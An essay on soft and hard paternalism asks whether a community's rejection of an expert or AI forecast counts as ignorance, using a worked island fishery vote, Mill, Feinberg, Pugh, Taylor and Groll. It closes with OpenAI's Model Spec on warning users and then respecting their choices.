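# When a people rejects an expert forecast: ignorance or reasoned disagreement

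## Four ways of acting against a warning

Paternalism is interference with someone's liberty for that person's own good, as when a law requires seat belts or bans swimming where no lifeguard is on duty. Philosophers disagree about when it is right, but many liberal writers hold that others may step in when a person is unaware of a danger, but not when the person knows the danger and accepts it. This rule is easy to apply to a swimmer who has not seen the warning sign. It is harder to apply to a political community that receives an expert forecast of disaster, from scientists or an AI system, and votes for the risky course anyway. The voters may be ignorant, or they may have judged that the expert is wrong or that the risk is worth running. The dispute is over whether their rejection of the forecast can itself be evidence of ignorance.

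### The man on the unsafe bridge

Most discussions of the subject go back to an example in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). The book's principle is that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people, not for the adult's own good. Near the end, Mill imagines a public officer who sees a man about to cross a bridge that the authorities know to be unsafe, and has no time to warn him. The officer may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty. Mill reasons that liberty means doing what one wants, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river".

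Mill then narrows this permission considerably. When harm is possible but not certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Others may warn him but may not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. Mill applies the same reasoning to the sale of poisons. The law may require a warning label, since no buyer can wish not to know that the bottle holds poison. But it should not require a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for honest uses.

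A disaster forecast at 60% and some years away is a danger, not a certainty, and there is plenty of time to warn people. Read strictly, the passage does not justify using force because of such a forecast. Later writers who built on the bridge example shifted the emphasis from how certain the harm is to how much the man knows.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Social Philosophy*, treated the bridge as a case of protecting a man from his own ignorance. For all the officer can tell, the man wants to fall into the river, or has some purpose that makes the risk worth taking. If he hears the full warning and still wishes to go on, he should be free to do so. The officer was still right to grab him, because most people would not want to run such a risk. The philosopher C. L. Ten, in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, also reads the passage as justifying a temporary restriction because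 of the man's ignorance. Feinberg drew the general rule that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is.

That rule is soft paternalism. Hard paternalism permits more interference. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's later definition, on which the hard paternalist would protect competent adults, against their will, even from the harmful results of their fully voluntary choices. Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, notes that Feinberg first wrote of "weak" and "strong" paternalism and only later of "soft" and "hard". Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, adds that many economists use "soft" for interference that is merely mild, which is a different idea.

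The soft view depends on whether a choice is voluntary, which Feinberg treats as a matter of degree. Drink, haste, compulsion and misinformation all make a choice less voluntary. A man who sprinkles arsenic on his scrambled eggs because he mistakes it for salt is at the bottom of the scale, since he is not choosing what he means to choose. A choice deserves protection if it is voluntary enough, and Arneson explains that this threshold rises with the size and permanence of the harm. Grill says, for example, that we may ask for much more evidence of a voluntary choice from a person who gives up her life than from one who gives up some blood. A people that gambles with its livelihood is closer to the first case, so the standard for it is demanding.

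The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* varies the example. The man on the bridge speaks only Japanese, so the bystanders cannot make him understand the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him back until they can establish whether he knows about the danger, and would let him go if he knew and wanted to die. A hard paternalist might still hold him. Together, the two versions include a man who receives no warning, one who cannot understand the warning, and one who knows the danger and accepts it. Neither includes a man who understands the warning but believes the bridge will hold.

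### Forecasts and calibration

A forecast states the probability that an event will happen by a given date, or would happen if a given choice were made. One outcome can rarely prove a forecast wrong. If an expert gives a fishery a 60% chance of collapse and the fish survive, the expert may still have been right, because the forecast left a 40% chance of survival. Testing forecasters therefore requires many forecasts. They are calibrated if about 60% of the events to which they assign a 60% probability happen, and likewise for other probabilities.

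Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. Suppose a hundred islands have similar fisheries, ten of which will collapse. A forecaster who assigns each fishery a 10% chance of collapse is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are in trouble. A second forecaster assigns 60% to ten fisheries, six of which collapse, and about 4% to the other ninety, four of which collapse. She is also calibrated, and her forecasts are far more useful. The two forecasters differ by fifty percentage points on each of her ten high-risk fisheries, yet both would pass a calibration check.

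Another problem is that a good record on easy questions shows little skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The solution is to give forecasters the same questions and compare their results. ForecastBench, a test that Epoch AI describes, does this with AI models. The models assign probabilities to events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so they cannot have learned the answers in training. Their scores are compared with those of the general public and of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

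By this measure the best AI systems are now very good. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, judged the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by about 20 points a question. So a people that receives a forecast from an AI may have good reason to listen. But these contests score questions whose answers eventually become known, and a forecast about a choice may never be tested. If people take the advice and avoid the danger, nobody learns whether the disaster would have come.

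### The island vote

Suppose an island people must vote on whether to close its fishery. Closing it would bring a certain loss of 30, in whatever unit the islanders use to add up their losses, but would prevent a collapse of the fish stock, which would bring a loss of 100. If the fishery stays open and the chance of collapse is *p*, the expected loss is *p* × 100, so closing has the smaller expected loss whenever *p* exceeds 30%. An AI forecasts a 60% chance of collapse if the fishery stays open. On that forecast, the expected loss from staying open is 60, twice the loss from closing.

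The islanders vote to stay open. Here are four stories about why.

In the case of *non-receipt*, the forecast never reached the voters, perhaps because it sat in a ministry's files. They voted on their own estimate of a 10% chance of collapse, which puts the expected loss from staying open at 10.

*Misunderstanding.* The people received the forecast and accepted the 60% probability, but they took "collapse" to mean a bad season, with a loss of 40. On that reading, the expected loss is 0.6 × 40 = 24.

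*Disbelief.* They know what a collapse is and what the AI's number means, but they only partly trust the AI. They give its forecast one-third weight and their own estimate two-thirds, which puts the chance of collapse at (1/3 × 60%) + (2/3 × 10%), or about 27%, and the expected loss at about 27. That is just below the 30% threshold for closing, which they would reach if they gave the forecast a weight of 0.4. With any more weight than that, they would vote to close.

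*Outweighing.* The villagers accept the 60% chance of losing 100, but they deny that closing the fishery would lose them only 30. That figure counts income and leaves out the fishing life itself, including the boats, the skills that parents hand on, and the reason the villages are where they are. They put the full loss from closing at 70, which is more than the expected loss of 60 from staying open.

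| Reason for the vote | Chance of collapse they use | Cost of collapse they use | Expected loss if open | Cost of closing they use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-receipt | 10% | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Misunderstanding | 60% | 40 | 24 | 30 |
| Disbelief | about 27% | 100 | about 27 | 30 |
| Outweighing | 60% | 100 | 60 | 70 |

In every row, the expected loss from staying open is smaller than the cost of closing, so each group of islanders votes sensibly by its own figures. An observer who had only the AI's forecast and the result of the ballot could not tell which row described the voters. That would take other evidence, such as what the voters heard and what they took it to mean. A real electorate would probably have voters in all four rows.

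The sum for outweighing assumes that the 100 already includes whatever a collapse would do to the fishing life. Suppose instead that the islanders added 40 for the fishing life to the loss from closing but forgot to add it to the loss from a collapse. With the 40 on both sides, staying open carries an expected loss of 0.6 × 140 = 84, against 70 for closing, so by their own values they should have closed. In a case like this, a vote that looks like a judgement about what matters can result from leaving a loss out of the sum.

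Feinberg's list of what a person should consider before taking a risk helps to show where the four groups differ. It covers the probability and seriousness of the harm, the probability that the risky course will achieve its goal, the worth of that goal to the person, and whether a less risky route exists. The AI's forecast bears only on the probability of the harm. Islanders who disbelieve the forecast disagree with the AI about that probability. Those who misunderstand it are wrong about how serious the harm would be. Those who think other considerations outweigh it are relying on the worth of the goal, which Feinberg calls the intimately personal factor and which makes it so hard for an outsider to say whether a risk is reasonable.

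### What would help in each case

People who act against a warning because they never received it need to be told about it. Dworkin's *Paternalism* makes this point about a smoker who does not know that smoking one to two packs a day shortens life expectancy by 6.2 years, and who therefore needs education and posted warnings. Receiving the warning may not change how people vote. Islanders hearing the forecast for the first time might give it one-third weight, arrive at an estimate of 27% and keep fishing.

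If the islanders have misunderstood the warning, the right response is to explain it. Once they understand that they would lose 100 in a collapse, not 40, their expected loss rises from 24 to 60, and they will vote to close if nothing else changes.

The remedy for disbelief is evidence that the forecaster is reliable. Repeating the number or explaining it in plainer words does no good, because the islanders already know the number and what it means. They lack a reason to trust it more. A record of the AI's earlier forecasts for other fisheries might give them one, and in this example a fairly modest gain in trust, from a third to a little over two-fifths, would change the result of the vote.

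In outweighing, the islanders know what the forecaster knows but care about something the forecast does not measure, so a soft paternalist has no reason to intervene. A hard paternalist will be less content, and Dworkin sees some force in both positions. He describes a driver who knows the accident statistics and still thinks the bother of fastening a seat belt outweighs the danger. He is inclined to call that weighing irrational, though he admits that he neglects to fasten his own. He also grants that we are more reluctant to accept interference over a difference of values than over a mistake of fact. If there is room for doubt about the driver, there is far more about islanders who want to remain a fishing people.

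Not every case fits one of the four headings. Dworkin also describes a smoker who knows the facts but gives them too little weight because the illness is far off. An islander could likewise accept the 60% and agree that a collapse would mean a loss of 100, but count that loss at less than half its size because it lies years ahead. His expected loss would then be below 30, and he would vote to stay open. It is not obvious whether he has short-sighted values or has failed to take in what he was told, and he probably could not say himself.

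### Where disbelief belongs

People who never received a warning or misunderstood it acted from ignorance on any account, while people who believed it but gave more weight to other considerations did not. The open question is whether people who understood the warning but didn't believe it also acted from ignorance.

There is a good argument for calling this disbelief ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground. On the view that others may correct only mistakes about facts, we may restrain him, but not a man who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Telling the first man about gravity may have no effect on him, and it seems odd to say that he must then be free to jump. The disbelieving islanders are like him in one important way. They do not want their fishery to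 collapse, just as the man on the bridge does not want to fall into the river, and they would vote to close it if they believed the AI. Feinberg took this side when he imagined a patient who contradicts a doctor on a medical question.

On the other side, the islanders have the warning and understand it, and they lack no fact that someone could simply give them. They have judged how far to trust a source, and their own 10% may rest on long experience of those waters. Gravity and arsenic are poor comparisons for a forecast, because it is settled that a fall from a high window injures people, and a chemist can test what is in the salt cellar. The 60% is an estimate, and it may be too high. Calling the islanders ignorant because they gave it only one-third weight assumes that it deserved more, which they dispute.

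Grill worries that presuming a person's consent to interference whenever she fails to foresee the full consequences of her actions would allow far more interference than Mill would have accepted. The judgement that a choice is involuntary has to rest on the chooser's state of mind and circumstances. Basing it only on how bad the choice looks imposes a standard of reasonableness on the chooser. So a soft paternalist who wants to treat the islanders' disbelief as ignorance needs a reason besides their vote against the forecast.

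If the islanders' disbelief is ignorance, a soft paternalist may overrule their vote and close the fishery, at least until someone has shown them why the AI deserves more trust. If it is their own judgement, he must let them go on fishing at 27%, even if the AI is right.

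## The view that disbelieving a reliable expert is ignorance

The case for counting the islanders' disbelief as ignorance can start from Feinberg, who otherwise strongly defends people's right to make their own mistakes. He examined the problem in three short conversations between a physician, Dr. Doe, and a patient, Richard Roe, who has asked for a prescription for "drug X". He published the conversations in a 1971 article and reprinted them in *Social Philosophy* two years later.

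### Dr. Doe and Mr. Roe

In each conversation Dr. Doe refuses the prescription because the drug would harm Roe. Only Roe's answer changes.

Suppose Roe answers that the doctor is mistaken and the drug will do him no harm. Feinberg notes that the state backs the doctor, because it treats medical questions as technical matters for experts, and presumes that the layman is wrong. If Roe takes the drug anyway, he acts on a false belief, and his action is substantially less than fully voluntary. He chose to take a harmless drug, but drug X is harmful. On this reasoning, the state that stops him protects him from his own ignorance without interfering with his real choices.

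Suppose Roe instead says that he wants the harm. He has the facts right, but people who injure themselves for the sake of the injury are so rarely in a normal state of mind that Feinberg lets the state presume Roe is not in one either. Roe may try to convince an objective panel that his choice is voluntary. If he succeeds and nobody finds signs of illness or derangement, the state has to leave him alone.

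Finally, Roe might say that he doesn't care about the harm because the pleasure will be worth it. Feinberg finds this case the most troublesome. Roe may be a convinced hedonist, and a state with the power to declare his philosophy unsound would inevitably misuse it. So the state must respect his choice unless the risk is wildly out of proportion to the pleasure. If drug X gave an hour of mild euphoria and then a violently painful death, there would be a strong presumption that Roe was not choosing voluntarily. If X instead carried a grave risk of cancer or heart disease after twenty or thirty years, as nicotine does, there would be no such presumption, since many normal people run that risk. The state could then tax the drug and keep reminding users of the ugly medical facts, but not ban it.

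So Roe may take the drug for pleasure if he believes the doctor, but not if he wants the same pleasure and doesn't believe the doctor. This is reasonable because in the first case he has weighed the risk against what he hopes to gain, which is his decision to make, while in the second he has denied the risk and so hasn't made a decision that others could respect.

Arneson thinks paternalism essentially consists in overriding a person's own evaluation of what is good for her, and he does not count a restriction as paternalistic if it is meant to give effect to that evaluation. The Roe who thinks drug X harmless presumably wants to stay healthy, and Dr. Doe wants the same for him and knows more about how to achieve it.

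### Rational beliefs

The bioethicists Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer made a more general case in *Should Informed Consent Be Based on Rational Beliefs?* (1997). Doctors normally need a patient's informed consent before they treat him. Savulescu and Momeyer argue that the information matters because it helps the patient hold true beliefs about his options, which he needs in order to form an idea of what he wants. But information helps only a patient who reasons properly with it. In one of their examples, a patient learns that his operation requires an anaesthetic and wrongly infers that he is likely to die, so the information does not help him. They conclude that if consent must be informed, it should also rest on rational beliefs.

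Savulescu and Momeyer do not require the choice itself to be rational. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, discusses their example of Jim, who knows all the good and bad effects of smoking, has good reason to stop, and still smokes. They consider his choice irrational but autonomous, or self-governed. Jim is in much the same position as the Roe who takes drug X for pleasure, and he gets the same freedom.

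Their main example is the Jehovah's Witnesses, who often refuse blood transfusions even when they will die without one. Bock (2012), in *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*, reports their charge that the Witnesses' beliefs about blood are inconsistent and unresponsive to evidence, and that acting on such beliefs limits a person's autonomy. These critics ask doctors to help patients deliberate better and care more about thinking rationally, rather than abandon them to irrationality. This duty to argue and teach does not permit doctors to transfuse anyone by force.

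If an irrational belief makes a refusal less than autonomous, a soft paternalist has much less reason to respect the refusal. BioEdge (2025) reports that Cheng, a student of Savulescu's, concludes that in most cases respecting a Jehovah's Witness's autonomy means giving the blood transfusion. One court held that a patient who disbelieved the doctors was incapable of deciding, but higher judges reversed the ruling.

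Pugh is more exact about which beliefs a choice depends on, and calls them "decisionally necessary". A man who agrees to a vasectomy without understanding that it will make him infertile lacks such a belief, and it is doubtful whether he has consented to a vasectomy at all. To identify these beliefs, Pugh asks whether the person could easily have achieved his aim while believing what he did. He frames this in terms of nearby possible worlds, which are ways things might have gone with little else different. If the person would not have achieved his aim in any of them, his false belief has disconnected his decision from his aims, and the choice is not voluntary.

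Pugh gives the example of Sheila, who is thirsty and drinks a glass of water from her kitchen tap. She has every reason to think the water is clean, but it is contaminated. Her belief is rational, but it still undermines her autonomy. Pugh reaches a similar verdict on a patient who is seriously ill and will die without treatment, but does not believe it. That patient cannot see the reasons for being treated.

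### The best forecaster available

Suppose the islanders have an AI whose past fishery forecasts have beaten those of every biologist and fisherman who tried to forecast the same fisheries. Dr. Doe is an ordinary physician with no such record, and Feinberg still counts contradicting him as ignorance, so islanders who contradict this AI would seem to be in a weaker position than Roe.

The islanders also agree with the AI about everything except the chance that the fishery will collapse. By their own reckoning they should close it if that chance is above 30%, and in Feinberg's view other people can assess the chance objectively. A state that closed the fishery would be applying the islanders' own rule with a better estimate.

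The philosopher Davis distinguishes between having been informed and being informed. As *Premature consent and patient duties* explains it, you have been informed of something once someone has told you and you understand it, but you *are* informed only if you also believe it. Davis argues that consent must be respected only when the person giving it is informed in this second sense. By that standard the islanders are not informed, and their ballot is no better a guide to their wishes than one held before the forecast arrived.

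This is a serious case, and a soft paternalist cannot answer it by pointing out that the islanders heard the warning, because Roe heard his too. The difficulty is in specifying what the islanders are supposed to be ignorant of.

### From "probably right" to "ignorant"

Feinberg first presumes that the layman is wrong, then in the same sentence treats this as fact by describing the layman as acting on a "factually mistaken belief". This is not a problem in his drug X example, because he invented the drug and can stipulate that it is harmful. But real experts can be wrong. Suppose a doctor turns out to be right in 95 of every 100 disputes with patients. A state that always backs the doctor protects 95 patients from a mistake and overrules five who were correct. This might be a sensible policy, but those five were not ignorant, and nobody can tell at the time which five they are.

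This view is also harder to apply to forecasts given as probabilities. Dr. Doe tells the disbelieving Roe that the drug *will* harm him, which is either true or false, but the AI gives the islanders a probability, which the fate of one fishery can hardly confirm or refute. Calling the islanders mistaken can therefore only mean that the evidence supports a higher probability than the one they assign.

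The AI's record is evidence of this kind, but an impressive record can mislead. Suppose the AI gave 100 fisheries a 60% chance of collapse and 60 of them collapsed, so these forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The local fishermen thought the forecast about right in 60 cases, and 50 of those fisheries collapsed. They thought it far too high in the other 40, and only 10 of those collapsed. The best estimate from these figures for a fishery where the locals object is therefore 10 out of 40, or 25%, which is below the threshold for closing and very near the islanders' own 27%. The fishermen evidently notice something missing from the AI's data.

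The disputed fisheries could just as well have collapsed at the same 60% rate as the undisputed ones, 24 out of 40, and the fishermen's doubts would then be worthless as evidence. So the AI's overall record, even if it is the best in the world, does not settle whether these islanders are wrong. Its record in cases where people like them disagreed with it would come much closer to settling that.

### Salt, arsenic and a known risk

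Sheila's glass of water shows that having good reasons for a false belief doesn't by itself make a choice voluntary, so it is not enough to say that the islanders thought hard about their vote. But Sheila doesn't know there is any question about the water, and the man who takes arsenic for salt at breakfast doesn't know there is any question about the salt. The islanders know what the AI forecast. They allowed for the possibility that it was right by raising their estimate from 10% to 27%, and they voted to accept that chance of losing their fishery. If the AI is right, they are running a bigger risk than they meant to, but it is a risk they considered.

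For Pugh this difference is decisive. A patient who doesn't realise that an operation carries any risk does not understand what he is agreeing to, but one who is wrong about the degree of risk can still decide autonomously. The test of nearby worlds gives the same answer for the fishery, because at a 60% chance of collapse there are plenty of nearby worlds in which the islanders believe just what they believe now and keep their fish. So the account that best supports Feinberg on Roe's flat denial gives very little support for overruling the islanders because their estimate is too low.

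A critic could reasonably object that the argument should not rest entirely on this test, which Pugh offers as only one way of showing that a choice is involuntary. It is also unclear how the test treats a risk that is already settled. The stock may already have fallen too low to recover, so that the 60% measures only how sure the AI is that this has happened. In that case the islanders' plan was hopeless from the start. Pugh considers a patient whose unknown abnormality guarantees a rare side-effect, and he answers that worlds without the abnormality are near enough to count. But then it is hard to see why worlds in which Sheila's water is clean are not near enough too. If they are, her choice counts as voluntary, and the test fails in the case it was meant to explain.

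The answer is also harder to accept the further the islanders' estimate is from the AI's. An islander who is certain that the sea can never run out of fish is very like the Roe who says that drug X is harmless. Much the same is true of an islander who puts the chance of running out at 1% when the AI puts it at 99%.

### Whose choice it is

Feinberg's treatment of the disbelieving Roe has trouble meeting a condition he himself sets. He imagines a policeman who sees a man about to chop off his own hand. The policeman may use force to stop him, but a tribunal must then examine the man's state of mind to determine whether the choice "really is his", not whether it is wise.

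Feinberg mentions a tribunal only for the Roe who wants to be harmed. If a tribunal heard the Roe who thinks drug X is harmless and asked whether the drug is harmful, it would be checking whether he is right, and he would lose whenever the experts testified against him. A tribunal on the fishery that asked whether 27% was too low would have the same problem. The AI would be the chief witness, and its forecast would be used to prove that the islanders were ignorant to reject it.

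The tribunal could instead ask how people arrived at their belief. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* describes Betty, a patient based on a real case, who refuses surgery for early-stage cervical cancer. She feels well, she thinks that people with cancer feel ill, and she is too prejudiced to trust her doctor, who is black. A panel could find fault with her reasoning without knowing whether she has cancer, because feeling well is poor evidence about an early-stage cancer and the doctor's race is no evidence. Pugh takes another example from the philosopher Rebecca Walker. Maureen, who has HIV, refuses an effective medicine because she thinks that she will either die in the next ten years or not, so the statistics are irrelevant. An islander who ignored the forecast because the fish stock will either collapse or not would be making the same mistake, even if the AI were a bad forecaster.

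I think the defensible version of the view is narrower. Disbelief counts as ignorance when it comes from reasoning that we can judge to be bad without assuming that the expert is right.

Scholars disagree about how demanding those standards should be. Bock cites a lenient definition by Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, under which a belief is irrational only if overwhelming evidence contradicts it and this is obvious to almost everyone with similar knowledge and intelligence. The islanders easily meet this standard. Savulescu and Momeyer set a stricter one, and Bock objects that if patients had to test their beliefs against opposing views, most people, religious or not, would not count as autonomous. He also thinks a layperson can rationally defer to trustworthy authorities within his own community.

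Islanders who take the word of their most experienced fishermen are doing much the same. But the fishermen also have a record, and in this example the AI's is better. Voters who know that and still follow the fishermen need a reason, such as the figures for disputed fisheries or a change in the water that the AI's data do not cover. If they have none, a tribunal could fairly say that they ignored good evidence, even without knowing whether the fishery will collapse. Voters who have such a reason are not in Roe's position, even if the AI's estimate turns out to be better.

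## The view that a warning heard and understood is enough

A tribunal that examines the islanders' reasons for doubting the forecast still judges their beliefs. On a more permissive view, nobody is entitled to do that. People who know of a danger must warn the others and make sure they understand, but the others may decide for themselves whether to believe the warning. The islanders may therefore keep fishing.

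Mill's rule for the bridge supports this view, since he does not require the man to believe a warning before he may cross. His reason for the rule supports it less, because a man who hears the warning but thinks the bridge will hold still doesn't want to fall into the river.

### Telling smokers the facts

The clearest policy of this kind is Feinberg's for cigarettes, with constant reminders of the risks but no ban. He wants there to be "no escaping the knowledge" of those risks, so that people who smoke do so voluntarily. By banning cigarettes, the state would be telling smokers that their informed judgements of what is worthwhile are less reasonable than its own. Feinberg finds that principle distasteful and thinks it risks tyranny.

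This objection to a ban applies to the smoker who accepts the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it. A smoker who reads the packet and decides that the doctors are wrong has not accepted the risk. By the rule Feinberg applied to Roe, who denied that drug X was harmful, this smoker is ignorant. Yet the cigarette policy includes no way to identify him, and once the state has published the facts, it leaves him alone along with everyone else.

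Shops may sell cigarettes without checking that smokers believe the warning only because it would be absurd to question them at the counter. A government could quite easily ask a few thousand islanders what they believe before a vote. So anyone who thinks that understanding a warning is enough needs to argue that disbelieving it doesn't impair the choice.

### Stalin's skis and the monstrous raccoons

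Many people who write about medical consent think that a false belief makes a person's choice less autonomous, and that this is why doctors must inform their patients. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor calls this the Standard View and makes a good case for it before rejecting it.

The argument depends on "deal-breakers", facts that would change a person's decision if she knew them. In an example that Taylor takes from Tom Dougherty, Courtney will not store anything that a dictator once owned. Candace asks her to store some antique skis and conceals that they were Stalin's, and Courtney agrees. Her choice is clearly defective. Now suppose that Candace doesn't know about Stalin either. Courtney's state of mind is the same as before, so if she was not autonomous the first time, it is hard to see how she could be autonomous now. Her ignorance seems to have made the choice defective, and the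 deception seems incidental. Sarah Buss gives a reason for this. If I agree to do one thing because I mistake it for another, then in a sense I never authorised what I am doing.

Other examples suggest the opposite. Members of the Canadian Health Coalition campaign against paying blood plasma donors because they think payment would make the supply smaller and less safe. Taylor thinks they are wrong on both counts. But they chose their goal, worked out how to reach it, lobbied the government and raised money, and it would be odd to deny that they were directing their own campaign. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids blood transfusions, and Catholics believe that it doesn't. At least one group is mistaken, but Taylor thinks members of both can decide autonomously.

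To break the tie, Taylor tells a story about Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knows raccoons only from Disney cartoons, and thinks they are a few inches long. When he sees real ones in America, he calls the police to report monsters. Whether Seamus directed his own action is a question about Seamus, but on the Standard View the answer depends on the size of raccoons. If raccoons really were tiny and he had met some freakishly large ones, the same call, made with the same thoughts, would have been autonomous. Taylor concludes that the Standard View bases its answer on the wrong kind of fact.

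Taylor also objects that a deal-breaker can be a fact about some other option. A person might agree to go out with Jill without knowing that Jack, whom she would have preferred, is available. A patient might pay for a brand-name drug without knowing that his insurance would have covered an identical generic. On the Standard View, neither choice is autonomous, and neither is almost any other choice of less than the best available option. Taylor thinks this confuses directing one's life with succeeding in it.

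On Taylor's account, someone reduces a person's autonomy by taking over his decision. He imagines a patient who refuses any blood-pressure drug with sexual side effects. One doctor knows that her drug has them and lies so that he will take it. A second sincerely believes it has none. A third gives him a list of side effects that she knows is incomplete but is too lazy to correct. She doesn't care whether he takes the drug, and would tell him the truth if he asked. The patient takes the same pill with the same false belief in all three cases, but Taylor holds that only the lying doctor has taken away his autonomy, because only she set out to make his decision for him. So facts outside a person's head can affect his autonomy, but only if they concern his mind, as a liar's plans do and the size of a raccoon does not.

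A critic could answer that the falsity of Seamus's belief does concern his mind, since the belief is his and it fails to match the raccoons. Still, the argument has some force when applied to the fishery. Whether 27% is too low depends on the fish stock, and it would be strange if the number of fish determined whether the islanders governed themselves on polling day.

However, Taylor's argument applies equally to islanders who never heard the forecast, to the man on the bridge before anyone warns him, and even to the man who puts arsenic on his eggs. None of them is under anyone else's control. So hearing or understanding a warning has no special importance in the argument.

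Taylor brings back the duty to inform by separating autonomy from consent. He describes a woman who believes that nobody should ever deliberately cut human skin, and who agrees to a lung biopsy thinking that the doctor will put a tube down her throat. She decided autonomously, but she did not consent to the incision, because it was not what she had in mind. But if the doctor had told her about the incision, and she had understood him but not believed him, she would still have had only the tube in mind. By the same reasoning, she would still not have consented. On this account, a person can decide autonomously without understanding what will be done to her, but understanding it is not enough for consent.

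A soft paternalist can also grant that the islanders are autonomous in Taylor's sense and reply that his own question is whether their choice is voluntary. Feinberg, who asks this question, thinks a nonvoluntary choice is as alien to a person as one made by someone else. Taylor gives a good reason to doubt this. The islanders' mistake, if it is one, is their own. A government that closed the fishery could claim to be saving their fish, but it could hardly claim to be giving them back control of their lives.

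### What changes once the man has heard

The argument from respect better explains why the line should be drawn at the warning. One version starts from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's definition of paternalism, which Groll (2018) sets out in full in *Paternalism and Rights*. A person acts paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgement or agency for someone else's, on a matter that is legitimately his to control, because she thinks hers is better or likely to be better. She need not be aiming at his welfare. According to Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Shiffrin sees such conduct as both an intrusion and an insult. The philosopher Jonathan Quong similarly says that the paternalist makes a "negative judgement" about the other person's ability to reason about what to do, control his emotions or stick to his plans. Quong avoids the word "inferior" because someone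 who hides a friend's cigarettes may have no more willpower than the friend.

On this view, an officer who grabs a man before warning him implies nothing about the man's abilities, since the officer simply knows something the man doesn't. Once the man has heard and understood the warning, he knows what the officer had to tell him. If the officer still holds on to him, the officer must think the man has handled the information badly.

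This applies to questions of fact as well as questions of value, because deciding how far to trust a source takes judgement. But it probably applies less strongly to questions of fact. Cholbi distinguishes three powers that people use to make choices: seeing that something is worth wanting, choosing among the things worth wanting, and finding the means to what they have chosen. His example is a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult son not to drink. She could try to keep him from learning about the appeal of alcohol. She could exaggerate its dangers. Or, if he has already resolved not to drink, she could hide an invitation to the pub from him. All three are deceptions for his own good, but Cholbi thinks the first is the most wrong and the last the least, because in the last case she accepts her son's goal and doubts only that he will carry it out.

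The disbelieving islanders share the government's goal and disagree only about the odds. So closing the fishery against their will would count, like the concealed invitation, as the mildest wrong on Cholbi's scale. But he ranks only interferences that concern the same goal, and he points out that people may mind interference with how they attend church more than interference with which pasta they buy. Villages that live by fishing are likely to mind a closure a great deal.

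The objection to substituting one's judgement for another person's also assumes that the judgement was theirs to make. As Groll observes, a hockey coach who substitutes one player for another takes nothing that belonged to the first. The islanders have no special authority over how many fish there are, though they may have it over what to do about them. The respect argument therefore needs a separate account of which judgements belong to whom.

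Groll tells the story of Fatima, who loves loud concerts. Her doctors tell her that without earplugs she may well lose her hearing within a year, and she ignores them. Her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she will miss a concert by the band Napalm Death. In a second version, he hides his own keys, which he has every right to do. Groll argues that Rob wrongs her both times, because competent adults have a right that others not act solely or mainly for their good without permission. Friends and partners usually take this permission for granted.

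Groll doesn't say whether Fatima thinks her doctors are wrong or thinks the music is worth it, and his argument doesn't depend on this. Although the right he defends therefore seems to cover disbelief, his claim is about hard paternalism. He sets soft paternalism aside as usually unobjectionable, and includes in it interference with people whose actions are "substantially nonvoluntary". If Fatima doesn't believe her doctors, Feinberg's treatment of Roe puts her in that group. To use Groll's right to protect her, someone would first have to show that disbelief doesn't make a choice nonvoluntary.

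Groll used to think paternalism was wrong because of its insulting motive, as Quong and Shiffrin do, but says that criticisms by Peter de Marneffe and David Enoch have more or less changed his mind. An obvious difficulty for the insult view is that the paternalist's negative judgement may be true, for example if an AI has a better record than everyone on the island. Cholbi answers that respect sometimes requires people to disregard what they know about how well others reason, much as a judge has to disregard hearsay. That evidence counts only when someone falls below a minimum of competence. A government could then accept that the AI forecasts better than the islanders and still treat their vote as final.

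That is a good answer to the charge that the islanders are poor reasoners, but a weaker one to the charge that they have one number wrong, since excellent reasoners can make that mistake. Cholbi describes soft paternalists as willing to hold back a person who "is not aware" that a bridge is damaged. He doesn't discuss whether someone who has heard about the damage but doesn't believe it counts as aware of it.

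Respect also limits how people may warn. Cholbi cites George Tsai's point that someone can give another person only good reasons and still fail to respect her, for instance by overwhelming her with them while pressing for a quick decision. Feinberg's constant reminders could come close to this. Overstating the danger would be worse. A government that announced a 90% chance of collapse when the forecast was 60% would be acting like the mother who exaggerates the dangers of drink. Cholbi ranks that exaggeration as a more serious wrong than hiding the invitation.

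### The rules for AI models

Companies that build AI models have to tell the models what to do when a user hears a warning and goes ahead anyway. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 is based on five values. One is to facilitate human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

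*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses how OpenAI wants its model to treat a user's choices. The model should consider how a user might respond to facts he has overlooked or to a chance to think again. If he is about to send an angry email that he may regret, the model can raise this and help him reflect. But it must not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. OpenAI warns, much as Shiffrin might, that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment". Mowshowitz's summary is that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them be idiots.

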